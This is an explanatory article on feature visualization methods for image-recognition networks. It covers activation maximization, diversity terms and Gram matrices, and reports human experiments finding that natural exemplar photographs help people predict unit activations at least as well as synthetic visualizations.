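# Improved feature visualization methods and how they compare with natural images in human tests

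## Feature visualization and the experiment in which natural images did better

Feature visualization is a technique for studying image-recognition networks. A computer constructs a picture that makes one chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible, and a researcher studies it to work out what that part responds to. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed the idea in 2009, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) recounts. The technique is still used, for example in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), which applies it to a network that processes images of patients' neurons.

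Feature visualizations can be striking, but for years nobody measured whether they help people understand a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked ten people to predict how parts of a network would respond to new photographs. Participants did well with computed pictures as a guide, but they did better with ordinary photographs, which the experimenters had included only as a baseline. Natural photographs are therefore the standard that later visualization methods have to meet.

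### Units and their activations

An image-recognition network passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers and outputs a score for each category, such as iguana or school bus. Most of the networks in this research are convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network contains many channels, and each channel slides one small filter across its entire input, producing a grid of numbers that are high where the input matches the filter and low elsewhere.

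Here, a unit is one neuron (a single cell of such a grid), one channel, or one direction (a weighted mixture of channels). Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Since a channel outputs a whole grid, Borowski and colleagues used the grid's average as the channel's activation, as did later studies of the same kind.

Training sets the filters, so nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to. The obvious way to find out is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most, which are called its natural exemplars. Their weakness is that the same things often appear together in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its exemplars would mostly show birds, and a viewer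 could not tell whether the unit was responding to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky behind them.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that building an image from scratch by optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. An image that starts as noise should contain feathers only if feathers raise the unit's activation, and it should contain no sky if sky merely accompanies the feathers.

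### Activation maximization

The procedure is called activation maximization. Write $f(x)$ for the unit's activation on an image $x$. The goal is the image

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f(x).$$

InceptionV1, the network in most of these studies (also known as GoogLeNet), takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so $x$ consists of about 150,000 numbers and trying out every image is hopeless. But a network is differentiable. For any image, a computer can work out the gradient of $f$, which gives for every pixel value the amount by which the activation would change if that value went up slightly. So the search can go uphill:

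1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the activation: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla f(x_t)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat some thousands of times.

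Optimizing an image for activation alone doesn't work, because the image still looks like noise even as the activation rises. It is full of fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to a human viewer. Olah and colleagues liken the result to an optical illusion for the network.

Part of the trouble is that almost none of the possible arrangements of 150,000 numbers resemble a photograph, and training shaped the network's behaviour on photographs only. Other images can raise an activation in many ways that never occur in real life. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. Another part of the trouble is that many layers shrink their input, either by moving the filter in strides of more than one pixel or by pooling neighbouring values into one. When the computer traces the gradient back through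 such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and every step of the ascent adds a little more of that pattern to the image. The 2017 article says that this is not a full explanation.

Every usable method constrains the optimization somehow. A common constraint is a regularizer, a term that penalizes unwanted images, such as those in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both remove noise, but they also remove edges, which units often respond to. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by combining two other techniques.

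### Fourier coefficients and random transformations

One remedy is to have the optimizer adjust the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). The coefficients specify how strong each wave is and where its crests fall, and the method computes the pixels from them.

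Optimizing frequency coefficients instead of pixels would change little without rescaling them. In photographs, low frequencies carry far more energy than high ones, so the method multiplies low-frequency coefficients by a large factor and high-frequency ones by a small factor before converting them to pixels. A step of a given size then changes the broad shapes a lot and the fine grain only slightly. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured that correlation in the training images and had the optimizer work in colour coordinates without it.

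The rescaling doesn't rule out any image. It leaves the peaks of $f$ where they were but changes the path of the ascent, and so which of the many local peaks it reaches. Olah and colleagues were not certain whether the rescaling only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a restraint. The ascent keeps improving for as long as it runs, which suggests that the rescaling only speeds it up. However, the rescaling reduces high-frequency patterns even when every other restraint is switched off.

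The other remedy is to disturb the image before each step. The published recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding away, with new random amounts each time. A noise pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the filters loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, but a shape such as a dog's ear stays intact. Over many steps, only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up.

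*Feature Accentuation* (2024) writes the whole recipe as a single formula. With the frequency scaling and the averaging over random disturbances made explicit, it reads

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z))\big) \big].$$

Here $z$ is the set of Fourier coefficients, $w$ contains the weights that favour low frequencies, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts coefficients to pixels, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The visualization is the image that $z^{*}$ produces. Olah and colleagues ran Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step size, for 2,560 steps per image.

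The resulting images are colourful and often show recognizable things, such as fur, eyes, wheels and different sorts of ball. They also depend on choices that people made to get recognizable results, so a picture can look meaningful because the method favours meaningful-looking pictures. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still raises this concern, arguing that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. Looking more closely at the pictures won't show whether this has happened, which is a good reason to test them on people.

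### The activation-prediction task

Borowski and colleagues reasoned that if a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. They tested this with a two-way choice.

One trial tests a channel in the third of InceptionV1's nine main blocks. On the left of the screen are nine images that push the channel's activation very low, and on the right are nine that push it very high. In this trial, all eighteen of these reference images are feature visualizations. Two photographs, the query images, are in the middle. One activates the channel strongly and the other very weakly, and the participant has to pick the strong one. The paper's project page has a simpler version of the question, which is which of the two middle images is more similar to those on the right.

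One of the photographs shows a frog. The images on the right contain eyes and earthy colours, and those on the left contain eyes and shapes that look like limbs, so both sets fit a frog. With no time limit, the participant clicks a 1, 2 or 3 belonging to one photograph, which records both the choice and the participant's confidence in it. A green frame then appears around the correct answer, the frog. For this unit, eight of the ten participants chose correctly with visualizations as references, and nine did with photographs. Each participant saw a different pair of query images.

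Experiment I, the paper's main experiment, tested 45 such units. The experimenters randomly chose one channel from each of the four parallel branches in each of InceptionV1's nine blocks, 36 in all, and added nine that they or Olah's group had picked out as especially easy to interpret. All ten participants knew convolutional networks, and most also knew feature visualization. Each participant completed three conditions: synthetic references, natural references, and a no-reference control showing only the two query images.

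The photographs came from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The weak query image was among the 20 that activated the unit least, and the strong one ranked between 91st and 110th for highest activation. The experimenters chose images from opposite ends of the ranking because they wanted to know how helpful the visualizations could be at best.

### What the participants got right

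Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural references, where chance is 50% and ± is two standard errors. Without references they were close to chance, so the query images alone were not enough to identify the answer.

The visualizations carry a good deal of information, but participants made errors on 18% of trials with them and only 8% with photographs. On the trials they got right, participants also reported being very confident far more often with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster, so a trade-off between speed and accuracy can't explain the gap in errors.

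Photographs helped more than feature visualizations in most of the network's nine blocks and for very different kinds of units, from those that respond to stripes and textures near the input to those that respond to parts of objects near the output. The hand-picked units help address the objection that a random channel often has no clear meaning to show. Accuracy was slightly higher on these units than on random ones with both types of reference image, though neither difference was statistically significant, and photographs still helped more.

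Results varied between individual units. For one channel, only four of the ten participants answered correctly with visualizations, while nine did with photographs. For another, nine answered correctly with visualizations and four with photographs. Ten answers per unit is weak evidence, but it suggests that the ten-point gap is an average over units that differ a lot, and that visualizations may well be the better guide to some of them.

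One objection to the design is that the query images are photographs, which gives reference photographs an advantage. A participant could match them by resemblance and learn nothing about the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people want to explain what networks do with natural images. That seems right about what users need, but it doesn't rule out matching by resemblance. In a later experiment with a different task, participants judged partly covered copies of one photograph, and the two kinds of reference were about equally useful.

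The result has held up on the original task. A second experiment in the same paper, which varied the number of reference images and included lay people, gave the same ranking. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 260 paid participants (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). The half who saw photographs scored 84 ± 3%, and the half who saw visualizations scored 65 ± 3%, a gap about twice as wide as in the laboratory.

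The 2020 experiment had covered only one network. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues extended the task to nine. They had visualizations for seven of these, and photographs helped people more in all seven. (The other two were vision transformers, a newer design for which they found no visualization method they trusted.) One of the seven had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which ought to make visualizations cleaner. This training raised the score with visualizations, but photographs remained far more helpful. The researchers also made the choice slightly harder on two networks by taking query images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell nearly to chance with visualizations.

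### Why photographs might help more

None of these experiments was designed to explain why natural images did better. Researchers have suggested several reasons, all still hypotheses, and each has prompted an attempt to fix the problem.

The simplest explanation is that feature visualizations look strange. People see natural scenes all their lives but have almost no practice with images like these. In the covered-photograph experiment of 2021, participants who saw visualizations agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs, which Zimmermann and colleagues attributed to familiarity. In Experiment I, participants answered slowly and hesitantly, and a few said the visualizations were exhausting to interpret. This fits the explanation, but it would fit just as well if the images were simply less informative. If strangeness is the problem, making visualizations look more like photographs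 should help. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) tries this by holding the strength of every frequency constant, to keep the images close to natural ones, and optimizing only the positions of the waves.

More worryingly, the images may consist partly of artefacts, patterns that excite the unit through pathways that photographs never use. A person could then understand the picture perfectly and still predict badly. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a difference in InceptionV1 by feeding visualizations of its output classes back into the network and comparing the activations in each layer with those that photographs cause. On the paper's scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of two different classes. The visualizations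 scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers.

That is strong evidence about how the network processes these images, but weaker evidence about Experiment I. The test involved output classes and no human participants, whereas people in Experiment I judged units in the middle of the network. *Feature Accentuation* targets the artefacts directly. It starts the optimization from a photograph, called the seed image, instead of noise, and penalizes the result when its activations in a chosen layer differ from the photograph's.

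Activation maximization finds a peak, and knowing where a function peaks reveals little about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues proved a version of this. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its lowest and highest activations, and knows both values. For any rule they use to predict the unit's activation on other images, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least half of the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint never errs by more than that. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the 82% correct result shows that real units are more predictable.

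It also can't account for the gap by itself, since natural exemplars are extremes too, chosen from the photographs that activate a unit most. But the synthetic images are more extreme. In Experiment I, they activated their units roughly ten times more strongly than the photographs did, so they may show a unit in a state that no photograph ever produces. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. Olah and colleagues had already offered a partial remedy in 2017, adding a term to the optimization that makes several visualizations of one unit differ from each other. This shows more of what the unit responds to, although each image is still optimized towards a peak in activation.

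Experiment I can't separate these explanations because its visualizations looked strange, may well have contained artefacts, and were certainly extreme, all at once. Showing people images from a new method that removes one of these faults would therefore test the corresponding explanation.

It matters just as much that each new method is compared with natural exemplars as well as older visualizations. Older visualizations are an obvious baseline, and beating them shows progress within the technique. But if a method raised accuracy on this task from 82% to 88%, it would clearly improve on the 2017 method, and anyone who wanted to understand a unit would still do better with nine of the photographs that activate it most strongly.

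## Several different visualizations of the same unit

Running activation maximization several times on the same unit may well produce nearly the same picture each time, even though the photographs that strongly activate the unit show different scenes. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues started from many random images and usually got the same result, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) recount in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Several groups have since looked for ways to get different pictures from one unit.

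A single visualization can mislead a viewer even when it contains no artefacts. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel in InceptionV1's third block whose ordinary visualization shows eyes and edges that curve downwards. A viewer might reasonably guess that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues produced several different visualizations of it, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs supported the interpretation that the channel responds to this texture, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat, which also activates the channel.

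Other units respond to things that have less in common. One channel near the output responds to many kinds of ball. Another responds to the faces of cats and foxes but also to car bodies, a mix that a viewer could not predict from any single picture.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains why starting from different random images often doesn't produce different visualizations. Its example is the complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation, almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. In a realistic model of such a cell, the activation stays above 80% of its maximum wherever the bands are, but one position activates the cell slightly more than the rest, so the ascent moves towards it. In the paper's demonstration,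 four of six runs ended at the same picture, which looks just like the picture for a cell that responds only to that position.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues used photographs to choose the starting points. They worked with a variant of AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. For the output unit that scores the category "bell pepper", their method takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers and proceeds as follows:

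1. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the second-to-last layer.
2. Compress those 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most. Then compress the 50 to two with t-SNE, a technique that places similar photographs close together on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest to its centre, pixel by pixel.
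5. Run activation maximization once from each average, instead of from noise.

A unit inside the network has no category of its own, so the method starts from the 1,000 images in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set that activate the unit most.

The ten pictures for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red ones, and green ones on the plant. For "grocery store", the method produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. An average of 15 photographs is blurry but keeps the general colours and layout of its cluster, which may be enough to steer the ascent towards one peak rather than another. Alternatively, faint traces of the 15 photographs may survive in the average, and the ascent may recover one of them. Nguyen and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right.

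The starting image does not always determine the result. An ascent that started from an image of stuffed peppers ended with whole peppers. For one unit inside the network, ascents from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended with what looked like a yellow dog. Users also have to choose the number of clusters by hand, and the method does not show how many different things a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* concluded in 2017 that the approach had achieved limited success.

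A more basic problem is that the method brings back some of the ambiguity of photographs. If the optimization starts from an average of photographs containing sky, sky in the result is weak evidence that the unit responds to sky. Nguyen and colleagues consider realistic backgrounds, such as a clear blue sky, an improvement, but avoiding this kind of confusion was a main reason for optimizing images from noise.

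Nguyen and colleagues compared their pictures with the output of earlier methods and judged their own more recognizable. They said this judgement was subjective, and they did not test the pictures on people.

### The diversity term

In November 2017, Olah and colleagues proposed a simpler method that needs no photographs. It optimizes several images of the same unit at once (four in one example) and adds to the objective a diversity term that lowers the score when the images resemble each other.

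Comparing the images pixel by pixel would be useless, because the optimizer could satisfy the term by moving the same pattern a little to the left. The method instead compares which channels are active together. Write $A^{a}_{i}(p)$ for the output of channel $i$ at position $p$ when the network processes image $a$. The Gram matrix of image $a$ has one entry for every pair of channels in the layer:

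$$G^{a}_{ij} = \sum_{p} A^{a}_{i}(p)\, A^{a}_{j}(p).$$

An entry of the Gram matrix is large if its two channels respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. The idea comes from style transfer, which uses Gram matrices to represent the style of a painting and repaint a photograph in that style.

The diversity term adds up the cosine similarities between the matrices of different images and puts a minus sign in front:

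$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\langle G^{a}, G^{b}\rangle}{\lVert G^{a}\rVert\,\lVert G^{b}\rVert}.$$

Here $\langle G^{a}, G^{b}\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert G\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each fraction is 1 if the two matrices are the same up to scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The optimizer then looks for the set of images that maximizes $\sum_a f(x_a) + \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to differences between the images relative to their activation.

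Take a tiny layer with two positions and two channels, one that responds to curved edges and one that responds to dark spots. Image A has a curve and a spot together at the first position, so the curve channel outputs (2, 0) and the spot channel also outputs (2, 0). Image B has the curve at the first position and the spot at the second, so the outputs are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The Gram matrices are

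$$G^{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine similarity is $32 / (8 \times \sqrt{32}) \approx 0.71$. The double sum counts the pair twice, so $C \approx -1.41$. Two copies of A would give $C = -2$, and so would A paired with a version of A that has both the curve and the spot moved to the second position, because the two have the same Gram matrix. An image with only curves and an image with only spots would give $C = 0$, the best possible value.

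Now suppose A activates the unit at 10 and B only at 9. Two copies of A score $20 - 2\lambda$, and the pair of A and B scores $19 - 1.41\lambda$. The pair scores higher if $\lambda$ is greater than about 1.7, because the added variety then outweighs the lost activation. At smaller weights, the duplicates score higher.

### Differences that mean nothing to the unit

If B also activates the unit at 10, because the position of the spot makes no difference to it, the pair scores higher for any $\lambda$ above zero. This is a problem because the optimization then favors adding differences that don't reduce activation, even if they are irrelevant to the unit.

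Such differences can be informative. If a unit's visualizations come in every colour, colour probably doesn't affect the unit's response. But a viewer can't easily tell from the pictures whether a difference shows something else that excites the unit or merely makes the pictures differ. Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the diversity term can make unrelated features, such as eyes, appear. The differences can also be unnatural. For the ball channel, the optimization didn't neatly separate footballs, golf balls and tennis balls into different pictures, as one might want. Grouping photographs first, as Nguyen and colleagues did, can give more natural divisions.

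With too large a weight, the images start to include things that the unit responds to only weakly. Cadena and colleagues dealt with this by setting the weight separately for each unit. Their objective, for a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, is

$$\sum_{i} f(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The middle term is an image prior, where $P(x)$ is the probability that a model trained on photographs assigns to an image. The distance $d$ measures how much the preceding layer's activations differ between two images. The last term depends only on the closest pair in the batch.

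Counting only the closest pair prevents duplicates, but averaging over all pairs may not. For example, the distance between two images of stripes for the complex cell can be measured by the shift between their bands, from 0 to 180 degrees. If three of six images are identical and the other three are identical with the bands reversed, the average distance over all 15 pairs is 108 degrees. If the six are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, the average is also 108 degrees. The smallest distance, however, is 0 in the first case and 60 degrees in the second. The 2017 diversity term adds up similarities over all pairs, so in principle it has the same weakness as the average.

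To choose $\lambda$, Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest one that left the average activation above 90% of the unit's maximum. In an early layer of VGG-19, allowing the activation to fall by up to 10% increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold for every unit, and up to a hundredfold for some. Units in a network of the same design with random weights showed no comparable increase, so training had produced the tolerance to these differences. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and any angle. Another responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, in various sizes and colours.

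This is better evidence than a set of attractive pictures, because the 90% rule guarantees that the batch as a whole still excites the unit. Cadena and colleagues did not test whether seeing the batch helps people understand the unit better.

### The diversity term in the human experiments

The diversity term is older than the poor results of 2020 and 2021, so it was not developed in response to them. Borowski and colleagues used it whenever they showed more than one visualization of the same kind, according to their appendix on image generation. The term was therefore already in use when participants in Experiment I did worse with visualizations than with photographs. In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues followed the earlier procedure and described the visualizations in their synthetic condition as nine diverse images. They also mentioned diversity as one of the technique's remaining challenges.

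The diversity term may even have made some units harder to understand. Borowski and colleagues looked at the channels that participants had found most difficult, and the reference images, both visualizations and photographs, seemed to them too varied for anyone to see what they had in common. Variety helps a viewer rule out wrong guesses only if the viewer can still find the common feature.

Contrary to another of their expectations, visualizations did not work best for units near the input, which respond to simple patterns. For one channel in the first block, the photographs made it clear that the relevant difference was between horizontal and vertical stripes, but the lines in the visualizations seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suggest that the diversity term may be partly responsible, along with optimization settings that nobody had tuned for those layers. The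 diversity term is a plausible cause because different channels in an early layer respond to lines at different angles, so rotating the lines changes the Gram matrix and improves the diversity score. Still, seven of ten participants answered correctly for this channel with visualizations and eight with photographs, so any effect the term had on the pictures made little visible difference to the answers.

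### One reference image or nine

Borowski and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing whether several visualizations are better than one. Twenty-three people took part, ten of them familiar with convolutional networks and thirteen not. They again picked the photograph that activates a channel more, this time for 80 randomly chosen channels from five of InceptionV1's nine blocks.

The experimenters showed either one reference image or nine, and either strongly activating images alone or equal numbers of strongly and weakly activating ones. They added the second comparison because some participants in Experiment I had said that the weakly activating images were crucial. Anyone who can recognize the weak query image can choose the other one by elimination. Every participant saw all four displays, with photographs and with visualizations, and answered 20 questions for each combination.

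| Reference images shown | Correct with photographs | Correct with visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |

The paper's abstract gives 65%, while its main text gives 64%. Borowski and colleagues present the results for the other two displays (one image of each kind, and nine strongly activating images alone) in a bar chart without printed percentages. They report that adding images of either kind tended to improve accuracy, especially with photographs, though some differences were not significant.

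Going from the smallest display to the largest raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs but only about 7 with visualizations, so the advantage of photographs grew from about 8 points to 19. The additional visualizations evidently gave people much less information than the additional photographs did, even though the optimization included a term to make the visualizations differ from one another.

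Experiment I used the largest of these displays. Its participants scored 82% with visualizations, compared with 72% in this experiment, and 92% with photographs, compared with 91%. The channels and participants were different, but lay people did about as well as experts, so expertise is unlikely to explain the drop with visualizations. The gap between photographs and visualizations was 19 points both in this experiment and in the 2021 online repetition of Experiment I. The ten-point gap in the original Experiment I may therefore be an underestimate.

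These results don't isolate the effect of diversity. A person who sees nine images has more chances to notice a recurring feature than a person who sees one, even if nobody tried to make the nine different. The diversity term compares images with each other, so it cannot apply to a single image. The experimenters therefore introduced it when they increased the number of images, and either change could explain the improvement with visualizations. The term could even have reduced performance, if the extra images helped by more. The query images also changed slightly. The strong query photograph came from the 40 or so that activate the channel most when there was one reference, but ranked around 100th when there were nine, which probably made the question slightly harder.

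A direct test of the diversity term would show one group nine visualizations made with it and another group nine made without it, using the same units and query images. No published human study appears to have done this. More recent studies compare complete methods. In the user study for *VITAL* (2025), for example, participants rated on a five-point scale how well pictures from different methods matched a set of reference images. Because the methods differ in many ways, such ratings can't isolate the effect of diversity.

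The examples from InceptionV1 suggest that the answer would depend on the unit. Different pictures for the fur channel corrected a mistaken guess about dogs' heads, but those for the stripe channel may have hidden the one property that mattered. If the term improved accuracy for half of the units and reduced it equally for the rest, an experiment that reported only average accuracy could find no effect.

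## Natural exemplars and visualizations shown together

In the experiments described so far, each question came with either photographs or visualizations. Researchers trying to understand a unit usually look at both, and there is a reasonable argument for this.

Natural exemplars are easier to interpret than visualizations, but a unit that responds only to a dog's eye will have much the same exemplars as a unit that responds to the dog's whole face. Visualizations look strange and can contain artefacts, but they may show the difference between the two units.

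In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ordered the available methods by how strongly they constrain the image. Weakly constrained optimization avoids misleading correlations, but its images are less like the inputs a network receives in use. Natural exemplars, at the opposite end, are realistic but full of correlations. A viewer shown both might use each kind to correct mistakes about the other. Exemplars also cover a wider range of activations, since a researcher can search a dataset for images that activate a unit only moderately, while optimization normally produces only the extremes.

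Olah and colleagues paired the two for the fur channel, using photographs to check what several visualizations had suggested. But photographs alone may be enough, so pairing is worthwhile only if visualizations add something for a viewer who already has good exemplars.

### Published tools that show both

In 2020, OpenAI launched *Microscope*, a public website that shows feature visualizations and natural images together for every neuron in the significant layers of eight or nine widely studied image networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Each neuron has its own link, so if a researcher claims that a certain InceptionV1 channel detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, other people can look up all three in seconds. Besides the feature visualization, users can see the pieces of training images that activate a unit most and plots of the unit's response to artificial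 test patterns, according to the AI news site Synced (2020). In 2021, OpenAI researchers again used feature visualizations and strongly activating photographs together to study CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

Serre Lab's *LENS Project* is a similar website for ResNet50, another convolutional network. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it lists the ten directions, or "concepts", that contribute most to the category's score. For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, patterns of latte art and the cup's handle, which the lab labels a bias. The site shows a visualization of each concept, and clicking on it opens crops of photographs that activate the concept. Visitors who don't click see only the visualization, which was the less helpful of the two kinds of image in 2020. The site's visualizations come from a newer method, though, so the 2020 result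 may not apply to them.

Thomas Fel and colleagues developed that method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They suggest that people found earlier visualizations less useful than photographs because the images lacked realism and people used them in isolation. They recommend visualizations as a supplement to other tools, partly because an unexpected picture may stop researchers from seeing only what they hoped to find.

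*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses only strongly activating images and no feature visualizations, on the grounds that optimized images are less effective and tend to be harder to interpret in vision transformers.

### The occlusion task

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the claim that visualizations isolate what causes a unit to respond. They reasoned that people who know the cause should be able to predict how the response changes when part of an image is removed. In one condition, participants saw visualizations and natural exemplars together.

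The two query images in their task are copies of the same photograph, one of the 20 that activate the unit most out of about 600,000 ImageNet training images. A plain square covers a different part of each copy. The square is 90 pixels wide, 40% of the image's width, and has the average colour of the pixels it hides. The experimenters compared all possible positions and placed the square where it lowers the activation most in one copy and where the activation stays highest in the other. The participant has to pick the copy that activates the unit more, which means judging which square hides less of whatever the unit responds to.

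The instructions avoided technical terms and referred to images that a machine "favours". They explained the task with two copies of a photograph of a bird and a dog near water. A square covered the bird in one copy and the dog in the other. The reference images contained bird-like shapes, so the correct choice was the copy in which the bird was still visible.

Covering part of a photograph might make it unnatural enough that networks process it strangely. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five top-scoring categories before and after covering. The categories agreed for 97.8% of the images.

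The experimenters used 18 of the InceptionV1 channels from Experiment I, one from each of two branches in each of the nine blocks. Fifty paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, completed each condition. Each person saw only one kind of reference and answered 18 main questions, one per channel. They prepared ten sets of query images, and five people in each condition worked through each set.

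Online participants may click at random to finish quickly, so the researchers fixed five rules for exclusion before they collected any data:

- Participants had to answer all four practice questions correctly within five attempts.
- They had to get at least two of three deliberately easy questions right, which the experimenters had hidden among the main ones.
- They could not choose the same side every time.
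- They had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions.
- They had to take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes for the whole experiment.

If anyone broke a rule, the researchers discarded that person's answers and offered the place again. People who saw no reference images did not have to meet the practice threshold, because the practice questions had no obvious answer without references. Their minimum times were also shorter.

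### Results for the five conditions

One group saw nine visualizations made with the diversity term. Another saw the nine photographs that activate the unit most. The mixed display contained the top five photographs and four visualizations.

A fourth group saw the same nine photographs as the second, but with everything blurred except one square. The experimenters placed the square where it kept the activation highest, so it showed viewers where to look. The blur hid details but left a general impression of the scene. The fifth group saw no reference images.

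Zimmermann and Borowski also answered every question in every condition themselves, to estimate how well people could do if they fully understood the task.

| Reference images | Online participants | The two researchers | Online participants' time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine visualizations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
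| Nine partly blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for visualizations, but the results section gives 67%, as does the abstract on the Zimmermann and colleagues project page.

Among online participants, the only statistically significant differences were between having no references and having some. Visualizations helped, but no more than photographs did, and combining the two brought no further gain. The blurred photographs directly address the weakness of exemplars by showing which part of the scene matters, but participants spent the longest on them and did no better.

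The two researchers scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain why everyone's scores were so low.

### How far common sense gets without references

People who saw no references still chose correctly 60% of the time. A photograph that strongly activates a unit often has an obvious subject, and a square over the subject is more likely to matter than a square over the background. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well someone would do by following simple rules of this kind. Always choosing the copy in which the most prominent object is less covered is correct 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as a patch of blue sky. With nine reference images, online participants beat these rules by only about four percentage points.

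The figure for the first rule depends on how one counts unclear cases. Three of the researchers marked the most prominent object in each of the 180 query photographs. For the 58 photographs with no clear answer, the analysis replaced their choices with coin flips. It then averaged the three people's scores. Taking a majority vote among the three instead raises the result to 70%, higher than the score of any online group. A vote among three people isn't a fair comparison for individuals working alone, but it shows how much someone could get right without knowing anything about the unit.

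Participants probably did use such clues. Of the rules the researchers tried, the one that best matched people's answers was to choose the copy whose square hid the less eye-catching area, as measured by a program that predicts where people look in a picture.

### What the mixed display could have revealed

The tie between the mixed display and photographs alone is weak evidence against pairing, partly because every display contained nine images, so the four visualizations in the mixed display replaced the photographs ranked sixth to ninth. The experiment therefore measured whether four visualizations are as useful as those four photographs. If five photographs already show what the unit responds to, the other four add little, and even useless visualizations could replace them without lowering performance. A website, however, can add visualizations without removing any photographs.

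The other difficulty is that reference images of any kind make little difference on this task. Nine photographs improved accuracy by only seven points over no references at all. Each online score has an uncertainty of about 3 points, so the difference between two groups has an uncertainty of roughly $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4$ points. The experiment might well have missed a four-point difference between the mixed display and photographs in either direction, even though four points is more than half the benefit of the photographs.

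The two researchers themselves scored 73% with photographs and 68% with the mixed display, which suggests that the mixed display was less helpful. They answered the mixed questions later, after seeing the same query images several times, so practice should, if anything, have raised their scores on those questions. But the difference is about as large as its uncertainty, and it comes from only two people, who had designed the experiment.

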